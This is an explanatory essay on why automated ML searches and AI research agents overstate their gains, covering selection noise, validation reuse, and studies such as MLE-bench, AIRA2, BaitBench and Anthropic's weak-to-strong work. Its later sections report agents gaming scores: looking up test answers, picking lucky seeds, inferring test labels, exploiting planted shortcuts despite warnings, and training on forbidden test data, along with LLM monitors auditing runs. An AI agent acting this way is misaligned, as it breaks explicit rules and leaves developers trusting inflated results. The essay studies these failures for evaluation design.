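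Letting agents accept worse versions has not improved results. *Greedy Is a Strong Default* (2026) compared greedy search with simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse version to escape a dead end. On a task of writing rules for diagnosing breast cancer, the greedy agents reached higher test accuracy in fewer rounds, but each method had only three runs.

### Similar candidates count for less

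The distances in the table assume independent candidates. Edits proposed by one agent are rarely independent, because they usually change a line or two of the same program and agents tend to return to the same ideas.

If every pair of scores has the same correlation, ρ, part of each score is common to all candidates and cannot affect which one wins. The expected lead is therefore multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.5, the best of 700 candidates leads by 2.22 standard deviations instead of 3.14, about as much as the best of 46 independent candidates. With a correlation of 0.9, it leads by about as much as the best of four independent candidates.

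Whether this reduces the proportion of luck depends on what the candidates share. Comparisons between them are more accurate when they share errors, because a shared error cannot change their order, though it can make the whole group look better than the version they are meant to replace. If every run starts from the same weights, a favourable start may help all of them. In Hu and Tang's experiments, all the rewrites in a round were tested on the same items and compared with the same current version, and only 44 to 60 percent of the variance in the error was specific to individual rewrites.

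Luck accounts for more of the winner's lead when candidates are similar in true quality but have independent errors. In the early stage of the example, error made up a tenth of the lead. That share would rise to just over half if the candidates' true qualities had a correlation of 0.9 and each run's error remained independent. An agent that tries 700 minor variations of one idea is therefore already in much the same position as in the late stage, even if better ideas exist elsewhere.

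### Errors with heavy tails

Under the normal model, the winner of a larger search is better on average than the winner of a smaller one, though its true performance may be lower than its measured score. This depends on very large errors being almost impossible. If errors are normal with a standard deviation of 0.001, an error of 0.006 or more in a candidate's favour occurs about once in a billion runs.

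In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve falls. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, analyse selection with errors of this kind. They write the score as *V* + *X*, where *V* is quality and *X* is an independent error, and ask what quality to expect among candidates that score at least *t*. If the error has a heavy tail and the tail of quality is sufficiently lighter, then

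E[*V* | *X* + *V* ≥ *t*] → E[*V*] as *t* → ∞.

A very high score requires outstanding quality, an enormous error, or some of both. When enormous errors are much more common than outstanding quality, almost all the highest scores belong to ordinary candidates with enormous errors. As the score threshold rises, the expected quality of the candidates above it then returns to that of a candidate picked at random. If the tail of the error is light enough and quality has no upper limit, raising the threshold selects ever better candidates.

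The theorem concerns a rising threshold, but keeping the best of a larger number of candidates has much the same effect. Ordinary seed noise is probably not heavy-tailed in a stable training set-up, because the loss is an average over many tokens. Runs that diverge produce extremely bad scores, which the outer loop discards.

Large errors in a candidate's favour are more likely than small ones to come from faults. For example, a data mix might contain the validation text, an evaluation might crash halfway and return an average over the easy part, or an edit might break the code that counts tokens. Such faults are rare, but they can produce a false gain many times larger than any real one. An agent that can rewrite the whole training program can cause them in more ways than a sweep over learning rates can.

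Even a rare scoring fault can make a larger search choose a worse model on average. Suppose that, in the early stage of the example, one candidate in a thousand has a fault whose false gain varies in size but always exceeds any real improvement. The chance that at least one candidate has the fault is about 10 percent with 100 candidates, about 50 percent with 700 and almost 100 percent with 10,000. A faulty winner is on average no better than a random candidate, so the winner's expected true gain is about 0.0065 with 100 candidates, 0.0044 with 700 and close to zero with 10,000.

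*Catastrophic Goodhart* doesn't measure how often this happens in training sweeps. It tested reward models, which score a chatbot's answers. One reward model's scores for 16,000 texts written by another language model looked roughly normally distributed. Kwa and colleagues take this as a sign, though not proof, that the errors are light-tailed too.

Light-tailed error also doesn't guarantee that comparing more candidates will produce a better winner unless the error is independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that it is in practice. In their example, quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Candidates within one standard deviation of the average have a normal error with a variance of 4, and all others have no error. The highest scores then come from mediocre candidates with lucky measurements, and in the limit of many candidates, selection achieves nothing.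 Something similar could happen in a sweep if the best recipes gave consistent results across seeds while the results of many mediocre ones varied widely.

### How often tuning keeps the worse setting

An overstated score does no harm if the winner is still the best choice available, so a more useful measure is how often overtuning leads a search to give up a better candidate for a worse one. To measure this, Schneider and colleagues take all the settings that ranked first at some point in a search, find the one with the lowest error on unseen data and subtract its error from that of the final choice. They divide the difference by that setting's improvement over the starting point. A value of 0 means the search lost none of its possible gain, 0.1 means it lost a tenth, and 1 means it lost all of it.

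Schneider and colleagues applied this measure to seven published collections of tuning runs. Overtuning varied much more between these collections than the totals given earlier suggest. FCNet showed almost none. In two others, more than half of the runs had some overtuning and more than 15 percent had severe overtuning. Across all the runs, about 70 percent lost less than a tenth of the possible gain.

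The earlier figures, 60 percent with no overtuning and 10 percent with a severe case, leave out the 38.5 percent of runs in which tuning improved test performance by less than 0.001, on a scale where accuracy runs from 0 to 1. Leaving them out is reasonable because dividing by a gain close to zero produces meaningless numbers. But these runs are also the most similar to the late stage of the example, when there is little real improvement left to find.

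To study the causes of overtuning, Schneider and colleagues analysed 14,400 runs of random search, each of which tried 500 settings. The odds of overtuning roughly doubled over the course of a search, although the fitted curve stopped rising after about 380 settings. The type of model mattered more, with CatBoost, a flexible method that combines many decision trees, having about five times the odds of overtuning of a simple linear model.

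Better measurement reduced overtuning. The odds of it fell by nearly half with 5,000 examples instead of 500. Repeated cross-validation, which averages the score over many different splits of the data, cut the odds by almost 40 percent compared with a single validation set.

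## Whether reusing one validation score misleads the search

An agent usually scores every candidate on the same validation examples. Luck from the random seed changes with each run, but an edit that happens to suit those particular examples will suit them again in the next comparison. Its false gain therefore stays in the score, and later edits can add to it.

Reuse also affects which candidates the agent tries, because the agent reads each score before choosing the next experiment. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse. Each score carries a little information about the validation set, so after hundreds of rounds the winning recipe could be overfit to peculiarities of the validation examples, even though the agent has never seen them.

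### Why adaptive comparisons need more data

Comparing many candidates on one validation set is fairly safe if they are all chosen beforehand. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) shows that estimating the true scores of *m* fixed candidates, each to within a margin τ, requires a number of examples proportional to log(*m*)/τ². Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 then only doubles the data needed. If each candidate may depend on earlier scores, the number of examples can grow in proportion to *m* itself, so the same increase in candidates can require 100 times as much data.

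They illustrate the danger with an analyst who has *n* data points, each consisting of *d* measurements that are pure noise around zero. The analyst wants a weighted sum of the measurements with a high average. No such sum exists, since every choice of weights has a true average of zero. The analyst first asks whether each measurement's average in the data is positive or negative, then gives equal positive weights to the positive ones and equal negative weights to the rest. On the same data, the expected average of this sum is

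√(2/π) × √(*d*/*n*),

when the squares of the weights add up to 1 and each measurement has a variance of 1. With 1,000 measurements and 1,000 data points, that comes to 0.80. If the analyst had instead written down 1,000 sets of weights in advance and kept the best, its average would have been only about 0.10. The adaptive analyst needed just one more query, and only that last query depended on earlier answers.

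An agent would do something similar if it tried a thousand edits that made no real difference and then combined all those that had raised the score. But this is a worst case, because the analyst's method collects only noise, while an agent mostly tries techniques that have some chance of working.

The harm also depends on how much the answers reveal. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) point out in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that if everything an analyst has learned from a data set fits into *k* bits, there are at most 2^*k* things the analyst could have learned. Each leads to one next candidate, so that candidate must come from a list of at most 2^*k*, which someone could in principle have written down before seeing the data. If *k* is small, adaptive reuse is not much worse than comparing candidates chosen in advance.

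The same paper uses this idea to protect a held-out set that analysts consult repeatedly. Its algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a candidate's average on the training data with its average on the held-out data. If the two are close, the analyst gets only the training figure. If they differ by more than a slightly randomized threshold, the analyst gets the held-out figure with some noise added, and the algorithm deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. Analysts can safely make a very large number of queries as long as few of them overfit.

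### Benchmarks that people reused for years

In 2014, Dwork and colleagues saw clear evidence of the problem on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition platform. Contestants repeatedly submit models and see their scores on a public leaderboard, and the organizers then rank the final entries on previously unused data. Dwork and colleagues wrote that comparing the two scores frequently revealed significant overfitting.

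Later and larger studies found much less overfitting. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, summarize two from 2019. Roelofs and colleagues examined more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Recht and colleagues followed the original procedures to build new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections that researchers had used for years. Models were noticeably less accurate on the new images, but improvements on the old test sets largely carried over. If researchers had mainly been fitting the old images, the later gains should have disappeared on the new ones.

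Researchers have suggested several reasons for this. Mania and colleagues argue that the models people submit make very similar predictions, so they count as fewer separate candidates, much as an agent's near-identical edits do. Feldman and colleagues show that a test set with many classes is harder to overfit through reuse. Arora and Zhang point out that successful methods can be described briefly, often as a few familiar choices of architecture, optimizer and training schedule.

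These reasons may not apply to agents. An agent can make as many comparisons in a week as a research group makes in years, and it may follow the score more closely than people who also care about elegance or publication.

### Agents that submitted the wrong version

The main evidence that agents do worse by relying on validation scores comes from MLE-bench, a benchmark made from past Kaggle competitions. An agent has 24 hours to build a model for each competition and wins a medal if its result would have ranked high enough among the human entries. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) ran AIDE and several agents of their own, called AIRA, on 22 of these tasks. The agents chose between versions by five-fold cross-validation.

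The medal rate implied by AIDE's validation scores rose throughout the 24 hours, but its true medal rate levelled off and even fell slightly.

To measure how much this hurt performance, Toledo and colleagues replaced the validation score with the test score, which an agent would not normally see. When they used the test score for the whole search, the medal rate rose by 9.4 points for the agent that used Monte Carlo tree search, 12.4 for the evolutionary agent, and 15 and 16.6 for the two greedy agents. When they kept the validation score for the search and used the test score only to pick the final submission, medal rates rose by 9 to 13 points. This was as good as using the test score throughout for the tree-search and evolutionary agents, and it gave the greedy agents more than 60 percent of the gain.

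So the agents had often built a better version than the one they submitted. Submitting the three versions with the best validation scores and counting only the one that did best on the test recovered about 10 points.

The 9 to 13 points are an upper limit on the gain from better selection, since no real selection method can see the test scores. Choosing by test score also favours versions that were lucky on the test data. The loss, which Toledo and colleagues call systematic overfitting, doesn't have to come from reusing the validation score. A noisy score would cause some loss even if the agent had fixed all its candidates in advance, because the winner's lead is always partly noise. The AIRA agents also kept improving in runs of up to five days, which would be surprising if reuse were steadily misleading the search.

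### Fixed splits, hidden labels and separate selection

In *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), several of the same researchers later tested whether overfitting was the right explanation. Their agent runs an evolutionary search on eight GPUs. Agents in earlier systems wrote their own validation code and could divide the data differently each time, whereas the AIRA2 agent does not control how its work is scored.

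Before the search begins, the researchers randomly split the labelled data once, and they use the same split for every candidate in every run. The agent trains on 80 percent of the data. Separate software scores each candidate on another 10 percent, called the search set. The agent sees the scores but never the search set's labels. The last 10 percent is used only to choose the final submission.

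The researchers compared AIRA2 with and without this protocol on 30 MLE-bench tasks. They measured performance as a percentile rank, where 100 means first place on the human leaderboard.

| | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the protocol | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Without it | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Difference | 16.5 | 15.0 | 19.7 |

The paper's text gives somewhat smaller differences for the last two columns, 13.0 and 18.4 points. Each average has a standard error of about four points, so the changes between columns could be noise.

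Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute the earlier decline to evaluation noise, meaning lucky splits and other false successes that misdirect the search, rather than to memorization of the validation data. They do not say how many points are due to each cause. Their evidence is that test performance kept rising during the search even when they chose the final submission by its score on the search set, which the agent had been optimizing against. Test performance should have fallen if the agent had been fitting that set. Choosing by score on the untouched 10 percent instead made only a marginal difference. Choosing by test score would still have done better, by about 4 percentile points after 24 hours and slightly less after 72.

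The table gives some further evidence that adaptive reuse was not the main cause of the difference. Damage from reuse should grow as an agent makes more comparisons, but most of the difference was already there after three hours. This is only suggestive, because eight GPUs can test many candidates in that time.

The result is good evidence that separate final selection was not the most important change. It cannot show which of the other changes was, because the protocol introduced fixed splits, hidden labels and outside scoring together. Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that true overfitting may become a problem as agents get more compute.

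### Strategies that fit into 32 tokens

Bertran, Roth and Wu tested adaptive reuse more directly. They gave Claude Opus agents eight tasks, including census data, images, language modelling and a reward model. An agent they call the explorer worked much like autoresearch and could see its validation score but not the validation examples. The researchers kept a separate held-out set of the same size to check the results afterwards.

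On each of the eight tasks, the agents reused one validation set for up to several hundred rounds. Validation and held-out performance still moved closely together on every task, and no overfitting appeared.

To test whether the shortness of good strategies could explain this, the researchers looked at 41 checkpoints where an explorer had set a new best score. For each one, a second agent read the explorer's records and described the strategy in a prompt of at most 32 tokens. A third agent, the reproducer, then trained a new model using this prompt and the training data, without access to the validation data or the explorer's code. If the explorer's success had depended on details of the validation set, a 32-token prompt could have carried very little of that information.

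The reproducers came within 5 percent of the explorer's validation result, or beat it, at 38 of the 41 checkpoints. Two of the three failures were on ImageNet and one was on CIFAR-10. Prompts of 64 tokens did no better. For one language model with about 30 non-standard settings, the researchers gradually shortened the prompt. Performance held up at 16 tokens and dropped sharply at 8, when the prompt could no longer fit the batch size and two architecture details.

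But the 5 percent margin is generous. Karpathy's overnight session improved its score by less than 3 percent, so a reproducer that missed the whole improvement would have passed. The same problem affects at least two of the eight tasks, which account for eight of the 38 successes. On SST-2, a test of recognizing positive and negative sentences, reproducers with an empty prompt averaged 91.1 percent accuracy, which is within 5 percent of the 94.3 percent reached by the best model from a related experiment. On the census data, the figures were 79.2 and 81.9 percent.

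Other results are more convincing. On a synthetic gene-expression task, empty prompts gave about 62 percent accuracy, while explorers reached about 75 percent in the related experiment, and all four short prompts passed. Bertran and colleagues tried empty prompts on six tasks and report that no reproducer given one came close to the later results on any of them. The short prompts therefore conveyed most of what the explorers had found, but the test gives little evidence about very small gains late in a search.

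### One-bit feedback and the ladder bound

The related experiment gave the explorer one bit after each model instead of a score, indicating whether that model had beaten the best so far. Bertran and colleagues call this a ladder mechanism, after Blum and Hardt's method for competition leaderboards. They ran each task three times with one-bit feedback and three times with full scores. On held-out data, the explorers with one-bit feedback did as well as or slightly better than those with full scores on all eight tasks, so the exact scores apparently gave the agents little that they needed.

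One-bit feedback also makes it possible to calculate a limit on overfitting. Suppose the explorer may test at most *T* models and set at most *K* new bests. Once its training data and random choices are fixed, what it does next depends only on the answers it has received. Up to the *j*th new best, those answers depend only on which queries produced a new best. The first query always does, because there is nothing to beat, which leaves

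*N*ⱼ = C(*T* − 1, *j* − 1)

possible histories, where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Each history leads to one particular model, so the validation data can do no more than pick from a list of *N*ⱼ models.

For a single fixed model and *n* validation examples, the chance that the validation score is off by more than ε is at most 2 × exp(−2*n*ε²). This is Hoeffding's inequality, and it applies to any score between 0 and 1, such as accuracy. Adding up this chance over all the histories and setting the total to δⱼ, the risk of error allowed for the *j*th new best, gives

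εⱼ = √( ln(2*N*ⱼ/δⱼ) / (2*n*) ).

Bertran and colleagues used 50 queries, at most 7 new bests and an overall error risk of 5 percent, divided equally among the 7. The last new best has C(49, 6), or about 14 million, possible histories. With 5,000 examples, that model's validation accuracy is then within 4.7 percentage points of its true accuracy. The margin for the first model is 2.4 points.

The same formula gives the margins for longer searches:

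| Queries | New bests | Margin with 5,000 examples | Examples needed for a margin of 4.7 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7 | 4.7 points | 5,000 |
| 700 | 20 | 9.6 points | about 21,000 |
| 10,000 | 7 | 7.4 points | about 12,000 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 17.7 points | about 71,000 |

The second row is roughly the size of Karpathy's two-day session, although the formula does not directly apply to his score, which was in bits per byte. The number of new bests matters more than the number of queries. With 10,000 queries, allowing 50 new bests instead of 7 requires almost six times as much data. If the 10,000 candidates were fixed in advance, the margin would be only 3.6 points with 5,000 examples.

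An exact score gives the explorer much more than one bit. Accuracy on 5,000 examples can take 5,001 values, so if the explorer saw the exact score after each of 50 queries, the same kind of counting would give a margin of about 21 points.

A margin of 18 or 21 points means only that this argument can no longer rule out an agent overfitting by that much. In the experiments, validation and held-out accuracy differed by at most 1.9 points. A more exact calculation for accuracies far from 50 percent cuts the margin by up to half. For the CIFAR-10 model, which reached 94 percent, the true accuracy could be at most 2.5 points lower or 2.0 points higher.

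The guarantee holds only if the developer sets the limits on queries and new bests before the search starts, not after seeing the results. The bound covers the trained model, not its recipe, so a recipe can still win because of a lucky seed. The prompt experiment is stricter in this respect because the reproducers had to train new models.

### Agents that can see the validation data

Bertran and colleagues also checked that their prompt test would fail when it should. They gave explorers full access to the validation examples and told them their sole objective was to maximize the validation result. On some tasks, they made cheating more rewarding. For CIFAR-10, for example, they cut the validation set from 5,000 images to 200 and gave 10 percent of the training and validation images wrong labels.

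The explorers trained on the validation data, some by fine-tuning on it at the end and others by mixing it into the training set. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10 percent better than the held-out result. Reproducers with prompts of 128 tokens fell short of the explorers at all 38 of these checkpoints and at 6 of the other 64. The test therefore identified every clear case of overfitting, with false positives in 9 percent of the rest.

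The agents could therefore overfit when they had the means and were strongly pushed to. Keeping validation examples out of their workspace is an easy precaution, and it prevented this kind of overfitting in the main experiments.

The stress test is less informative about adaptive reuse because its overfit models had trained on the validation examples. That is much cruder than learning about the examples through hundreds of scores, and the researchers say they did not try to imitate subtler forms of overfitting. A search that gained one percent by fitting its validation set would count as honest under the 10 percent threshold, and its reproducers would probably pass. The main experiments are also small compared with the searches that developers may soon run. Their GPU training runs lasted five to ten minutes, and no explorer made close to 10,000 comparisons.

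The two lines of research are broadly consistent. The agents that lost the most on MLE-bench scored their candidates with their own code on changing splits. Reuse did little visible harm in AIRA2 and the work of Bertran and colleagues, where outside software scored every candidate on the same hidden examples. For searches of a few hundred candidates, unreliable measurement seems to be a bigger danger than reuse.

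### Faults that the held-out data share

A small gap between validation and held-out scores shows that a candidate does about as well on new examples of the same kind, by the same measure. Both sets normally come from one pool. For most of their tasks, Bertran and colleagues made the two sets by splitting the standard evaluation data in half at random. Any fault in the pool or the measure affects both scores, so comparing them will not reveal it.

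One of the eight tasks was to train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers. If those people tended to prefer flattering answers, a model that learned to reward flattery would do equally well on both halves. The OLMo-2 model with a weight decay of 0.1 would probably also have passed every test described here, although it was the worse model to fine-tune.

A broken scoring program can give wrong scores without producing a gap between validation and held-out results. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe an agent whose code stored the correct answers as text while its scoring function expected numbers. The function then returned an error of exactly zero, a perfect score, whatever the model predicted, and it would have done the same on any held-out set.

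Another weakness of public benchmarks is that the language model behind the agent may have been trained on both halves. Bertran and colleagues think this does not explain their results, because the explorers improved gradually and the reproducers did badly with the shortest prompts. They accept that only data collected after the model's training could confirm this.

An agent may also find the test answers while it works. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran AIRA2 on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 research tasks, and it beat the best published result on 11 of them. They read the code of every solution and found problems in 5 of the 11. On FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, the agent had downloaded the original dataset and built a table that matched each test question to its known answer. It scored a perfect 1.0 on the test data, compared with 0.78 for the best published result.

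## When agents raise the score without doing the task

A grid sweep could not have found the FinQA answers, because it only runs through a list of settings, such as five learning rates combined with four strengths of weight decay, and records one score for each combination. Nothing in the program represents what the score measures. A sweep can still select a setting that improves the score without improving the model, as with β in DPO, but only if somebody listed that setting, and it will try that setting no more often than any other.

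A research agent has much more information, because it reads the task description, looks through the data and often sees the scoring code. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, point out that moving the scoring to a separate environment doesn't prevent the agent from learning how it is scored, because it can often infer how the scoring works. The agent can then look for differences between doing the task and raising the score, and use its next edit to exploit one of them.

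When an agent looks for scoring faults, a search needs fewer candidates before an exploit is likely. In the earlier example, one candidate in a thousand had a fault by accident, so a search needed about 700 candidates for an even chance of including one. If an agent finds a fault in one of every ten attempts, ten candidates give a 65 percent chance.

### Nine agents on one research problem

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic had agents work on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a capable model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. Researchers study this problem because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The teacher was a language model with half a billion parameters, and the student was one with four billion. In the main task, the teacher predicted which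 of two chatbot answers people preferred, and the student had to learn from those predictions. The teacher did better than chance but made many mistakes.

The score was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's performance − teacher's performance) / (best performance − teacher's performance)

The best performance is the same student's score when trained on correct labels. Suppose the teacher gets 60 percent of the test questions right, and a student trained on correct labels gets 80 percent. A method that brings the student to 75 percent using only the teacher's labels has a PGR of 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means the teacher's labels worked as well as correct ones.

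Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, then worked for five days, a total of 800 agent-hours, and their best method reached 0.97. Computing and model use cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The comparison somewhat favors the agents. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total, and they were tuning existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. Still, the agents' lead is very large, and each hour of their work cost little.

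Each agent worked in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment from which the researchers had removed the training and test labels. To test a method, the agent sent the student's predictions to a remote server, which returned the PGR. The agents shared findings on a forum and could download each other's code.

Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different but deliberately vague direction, such as reweighting the training data. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, mainly self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The researchers had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families and calculated the entropy of the mix, a measure of how evenly the agents were spread across the families. Entropy fell quickly only when the directions were left out. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter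 account of the study, the undirected agents made much less progress but still reached almost three times the human PGR.

When nine agents pursue one idea, they produce similar candidates, which add less to a search than independent ones. Extra planning did not help in development runs. A list of specific ideas that Claude wrote in advance was also heavily skewed towards self-training, and agents that had to follow a fixed workflow did worse than agents that organized their own work.

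The researchers also worried that agents might raise the score by combining many tricks, which would suggest that the agents were fitting a single dataset. They tracked each method's complexity by counting lines of code, before and after simplifying it, and by asking Claude to rate it. Complexity rose with PGR at first, then stayed nearly level while PGR kept rising. This is somewhat reassuring, although a simple method can also exploit a dataset.

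### Shortcuts and lucky seeds

The study's two other tasks were to judge whether answers to mathematics problems were right and whether code worked. Wen and colleagues had tried to remove shortcuts from the data. In the coding task, for example, they balanced correct and incorrect solutions at every level of difficulty, so a model could not do well just by calling the hard ones wrong.

The agents found other shortcuts. In the mathematics task, the most common answer to a problem was often the right one, so a student could choose it and ignore the teacher. In the coding task, agents worked out which solutions came from the same language model and which groups had more correct ones. They also ran the code against tests of their own. Running the code is a sensible way to check it, but it requires no teacher, and the purpose of the experiment was to learn from a weak one.

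The researchers therefore used only the chat task for the main search, because it was harder to exploit. But the scoring server accepted unlimited submissions, so agents tried many random seeds and kept the model that scored best. In an extreme case, an agent used the lucky model to train the next one and repeated the process. Agents also worked out the labels of a few test examples from how the score changed between submissions. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had in effect become a validation set.

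When an agent picks seeds to raise its score, it deliberately produces a run that wins by chance. People also pick seeds, and a sweep over seeds would do it automatically.

Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Under any limit loose enough to be practical, the agents rationed their submissions and still used the same exploits. One-bit feedback, which worked well for Bertran and colleagues, might make labels harder to extract because each result would reveal less, but it would not stop an agent from choosing the most common answer to a mathematics problem.

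None of the authors had predicted these exploits, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified the gamed entries, so the PGR of 0.97 should not depend on any known exploit. But it is the highest of many scores on data the agents could query without limit, so it is probably somewhat too high.

### Whether the winning methods worked elsewhere

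A better test is to apply a method to data that the search never used. The researchers tried two methods from the chat task on the mathematics and coding tasks, adjusting the settings but not the methods. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. Anthropic describes the coding score as double the human baseline. The other method reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse at coding. It relied heavily on the guesses the student made before training, which were much less accurate for code.

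The success of the best method suggests that most of its gain on the chat task was real. But two methods are too few to show how often the agents' ideas transfer, and the researchers chose them from the most successful.

Each task had a second test set with a different kind of example. In mathematics, the second set came from a different competition than the training problems. Methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data also did well on these second sets, because the same patterns were present there. Testing on somewhat different data would therefore not have exposed the shortcuts. Wen and colleagues recommend using several datasets during the search and testing the winning methods on entirely new ones.

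They also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates where the weak teacher is probably wrong, combines that estimate with the strong model's own judgement, and trains on the corrected labels. Its best version improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes it as the agents' most effective method, but its PGR on the chat task was 0.78 according to the longer post, well below 0.97.

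The researchers suspect the problem was how they obtained the strong model's judgement. They had asked it only to choose between A and B in a single token, and its preferences on the production data were too weak to correct many labels. The result fits their view that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with, but one trial of one method cannot show that the agents' ideas fail at scale.

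A search on small models can also discard good ideas. Methods based on reinforcement learning or on examples in the prompt mostly failed here, but they might work on more capable models. In production, a method must also run efficiently on the available hardware and fit the existing software, and PGR measures neither. Wen and colleagues could still understand the agents' methods, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. They expect the methods to become harder to understand and check if developers reward agents only for results.

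### Planted shortcuts

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents use a shortcut when they could do the task properly, which the weak-to-strong study does not show. It has three tasks built from synthetic tables. In each, an agent edits a program that predicts a target from 50 columns of numbers, and sees the program's score on a public test set. The researchers planted a shortcut in the public data and removed it from a hidden test set, so a program that depends on the shortcut does much worse on the hidden data.

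In the entity-overlap task, the rows come in groups, as if several came from the same user. The target is

*y* = learnable signal + group offset + noise,

where the columns contain no information about the offset. The same groups appear in the training data and the public test set, so a program can look up each group's average. The hidden set has only new groups. In the near-duplicate task, the training data contain near copies of the public test rows with the same targets, which a program can simply copy. In the no-signal task, every label is a coin flip. No honest method can reliably beat 50 percent, so a program that scores well above that has fitted the public labels.

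The researchers tested seven agents and planned 180 runs for each. In half the runs, they told the agent to get the best score and did not mention validity. In the other half, they added a validity rule warning against leaked data, duplicates, overlapping groups and other shortcuts. Two language models judged whether each final program was an exploit.

| Agent | Exploits without the validity rule | Exploits with the validity rule |
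|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All agents | 60.2% | 54.0% |

The overall rate was 57.1 percent. Kimi's low figure is misleading because Kimi recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs. Among its runs with recorded experiments, the rate was 46.8 percent.

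The validity rule lowered the average by 6.2 points, and most of that drop came from GPT-5.4. Prasad and colleagues also asked agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it. This made little difference. The rate was 56.3 percent with these judgments and 55.6 percent without them.

The rate was 82.5 percent in the entity-overlap task, 72.5 percent in the near-duplicate task and 16.3 percent in the no-signal task. Across all three tasks, the rate fell from 70.7 percent with 100 rows of data to 47.9 percent with 100,000. Prasad and colleagues suggest that more data makes the honest signal easier to learn, though the entity-overlap task did not show the same decline.

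These figures depend on a broad definition of an exploit. The judges were told to include programs that ended with a large gap between public and hidden scores through ordinary optimization. Looking up a known user's average is also a legitimate technique if the model will serve the same users, and agents without the validity rule had not been told that the model would have to predict for new groups. This defense is weaker for the agents that had received the warning, whose rate was 54.0 percent.

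Another language model checked for signs that the agents knew what they were doing. For six of the seven agents, it found such signs in 88 to 100 percent of the runs that both judges had called exploits. But even describing the shortcut as a successful strategy counted as a sign. DeepSeek did this in 77.9 percent of its exploit runs and questioned the method's validity in only 1.1 percent, while Claude Sonnet questioned it in 34.7 percent. An agent can notice a pattern without recognizing that using it is illegitimate. If it questions the method and submits it anyway, it is less likely to have misunderstood the task.

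### Are badly built tasks to blame?

Better tasks might prevent these exploits, all of which arguably depended on faults in the tasks. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* supports this. The company ran 153 searches on the nanoGPT speedrun with 18 models, some for as long as eight days. In earlier runs, agents had manipulated the number of samples to pass the statistical test and had stopped training runs much too early. In response, the company fixed the seeds and the program that verified records, and had another language model audit every run hourly. After hundreds of reports without any cheating, the company switched the auditor off.

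The monitor could have missed a subtle exploit, but the speedrun's eight-run rule also left little room for one.

Prasad and colleagues ran autoresearch unchanged with five agents and saw no cheating. They then told the agents that a funding decision depended on the results, cut the computing time and set unattainable targets, but still saw no clear cases of cheating.

The initial hypothesis was that autoresearch's orderly procedure kept agents from cheating, since it requires them to log every experiment. In a small test on another benchmark, adding a logging instruction reduced cheating from two of three runs to none of three. But BaitBench copied much of the autoresearch procedure, including the log, and agents still used exploits in more than half of its runs. The shortcuts in the data therefore seem to have mattered more than the procedure.

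Open-ended research tasks are much harder to build without loopholes. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found unprompted exploits in 30.5 percent of open-ended research tasks, compared with 2.9 percent of narrow ones.

Developers also tend to discover a fault only after an agent has used it. Prime Intellect knew what to fix because earlier agents had abused its rules. Wen and colleagues took considerable care in advance but predicted none of the exploits. Repairs are worthwhile, but a task that one group of agents failed to exploit may still have faults that the next group will find.

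Even a well-built task can produce changes that are hard to classify. METR (2026) ran six expensive agent searches on another version of the speedrun, one that measures training time. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make gains, but these disappeared when METR measured their final recipes again, so the gains had been measurement noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but only about 70 percent of the best agents' changes met the project maintainer's standards for adoption.

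The other 30 percent were not necessarily exploits, since a maintainer can reject a change for other reasons. But Li and colleagues report that METR saw agents freeze part of the model or stop training the moment it reached the target loss. Both tactics are possible when a rule measures only the time to a target. They also report that METR needed the maintainer's help to tell these brittle gains from legitimate ones.

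### Clear rules and better models

Telling agents what they may not do may not be enough to stop them from doing it. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours on one GPU to train a small base model to do well on a particular benchmark. The instructions forbade training on the test data, changing the evaluation and submitting a different model, and the agents often repeated these rules in their notes. In a later round with more agents, a language model that audited the runs still flagged contaminated training data 23 times, across five agents.

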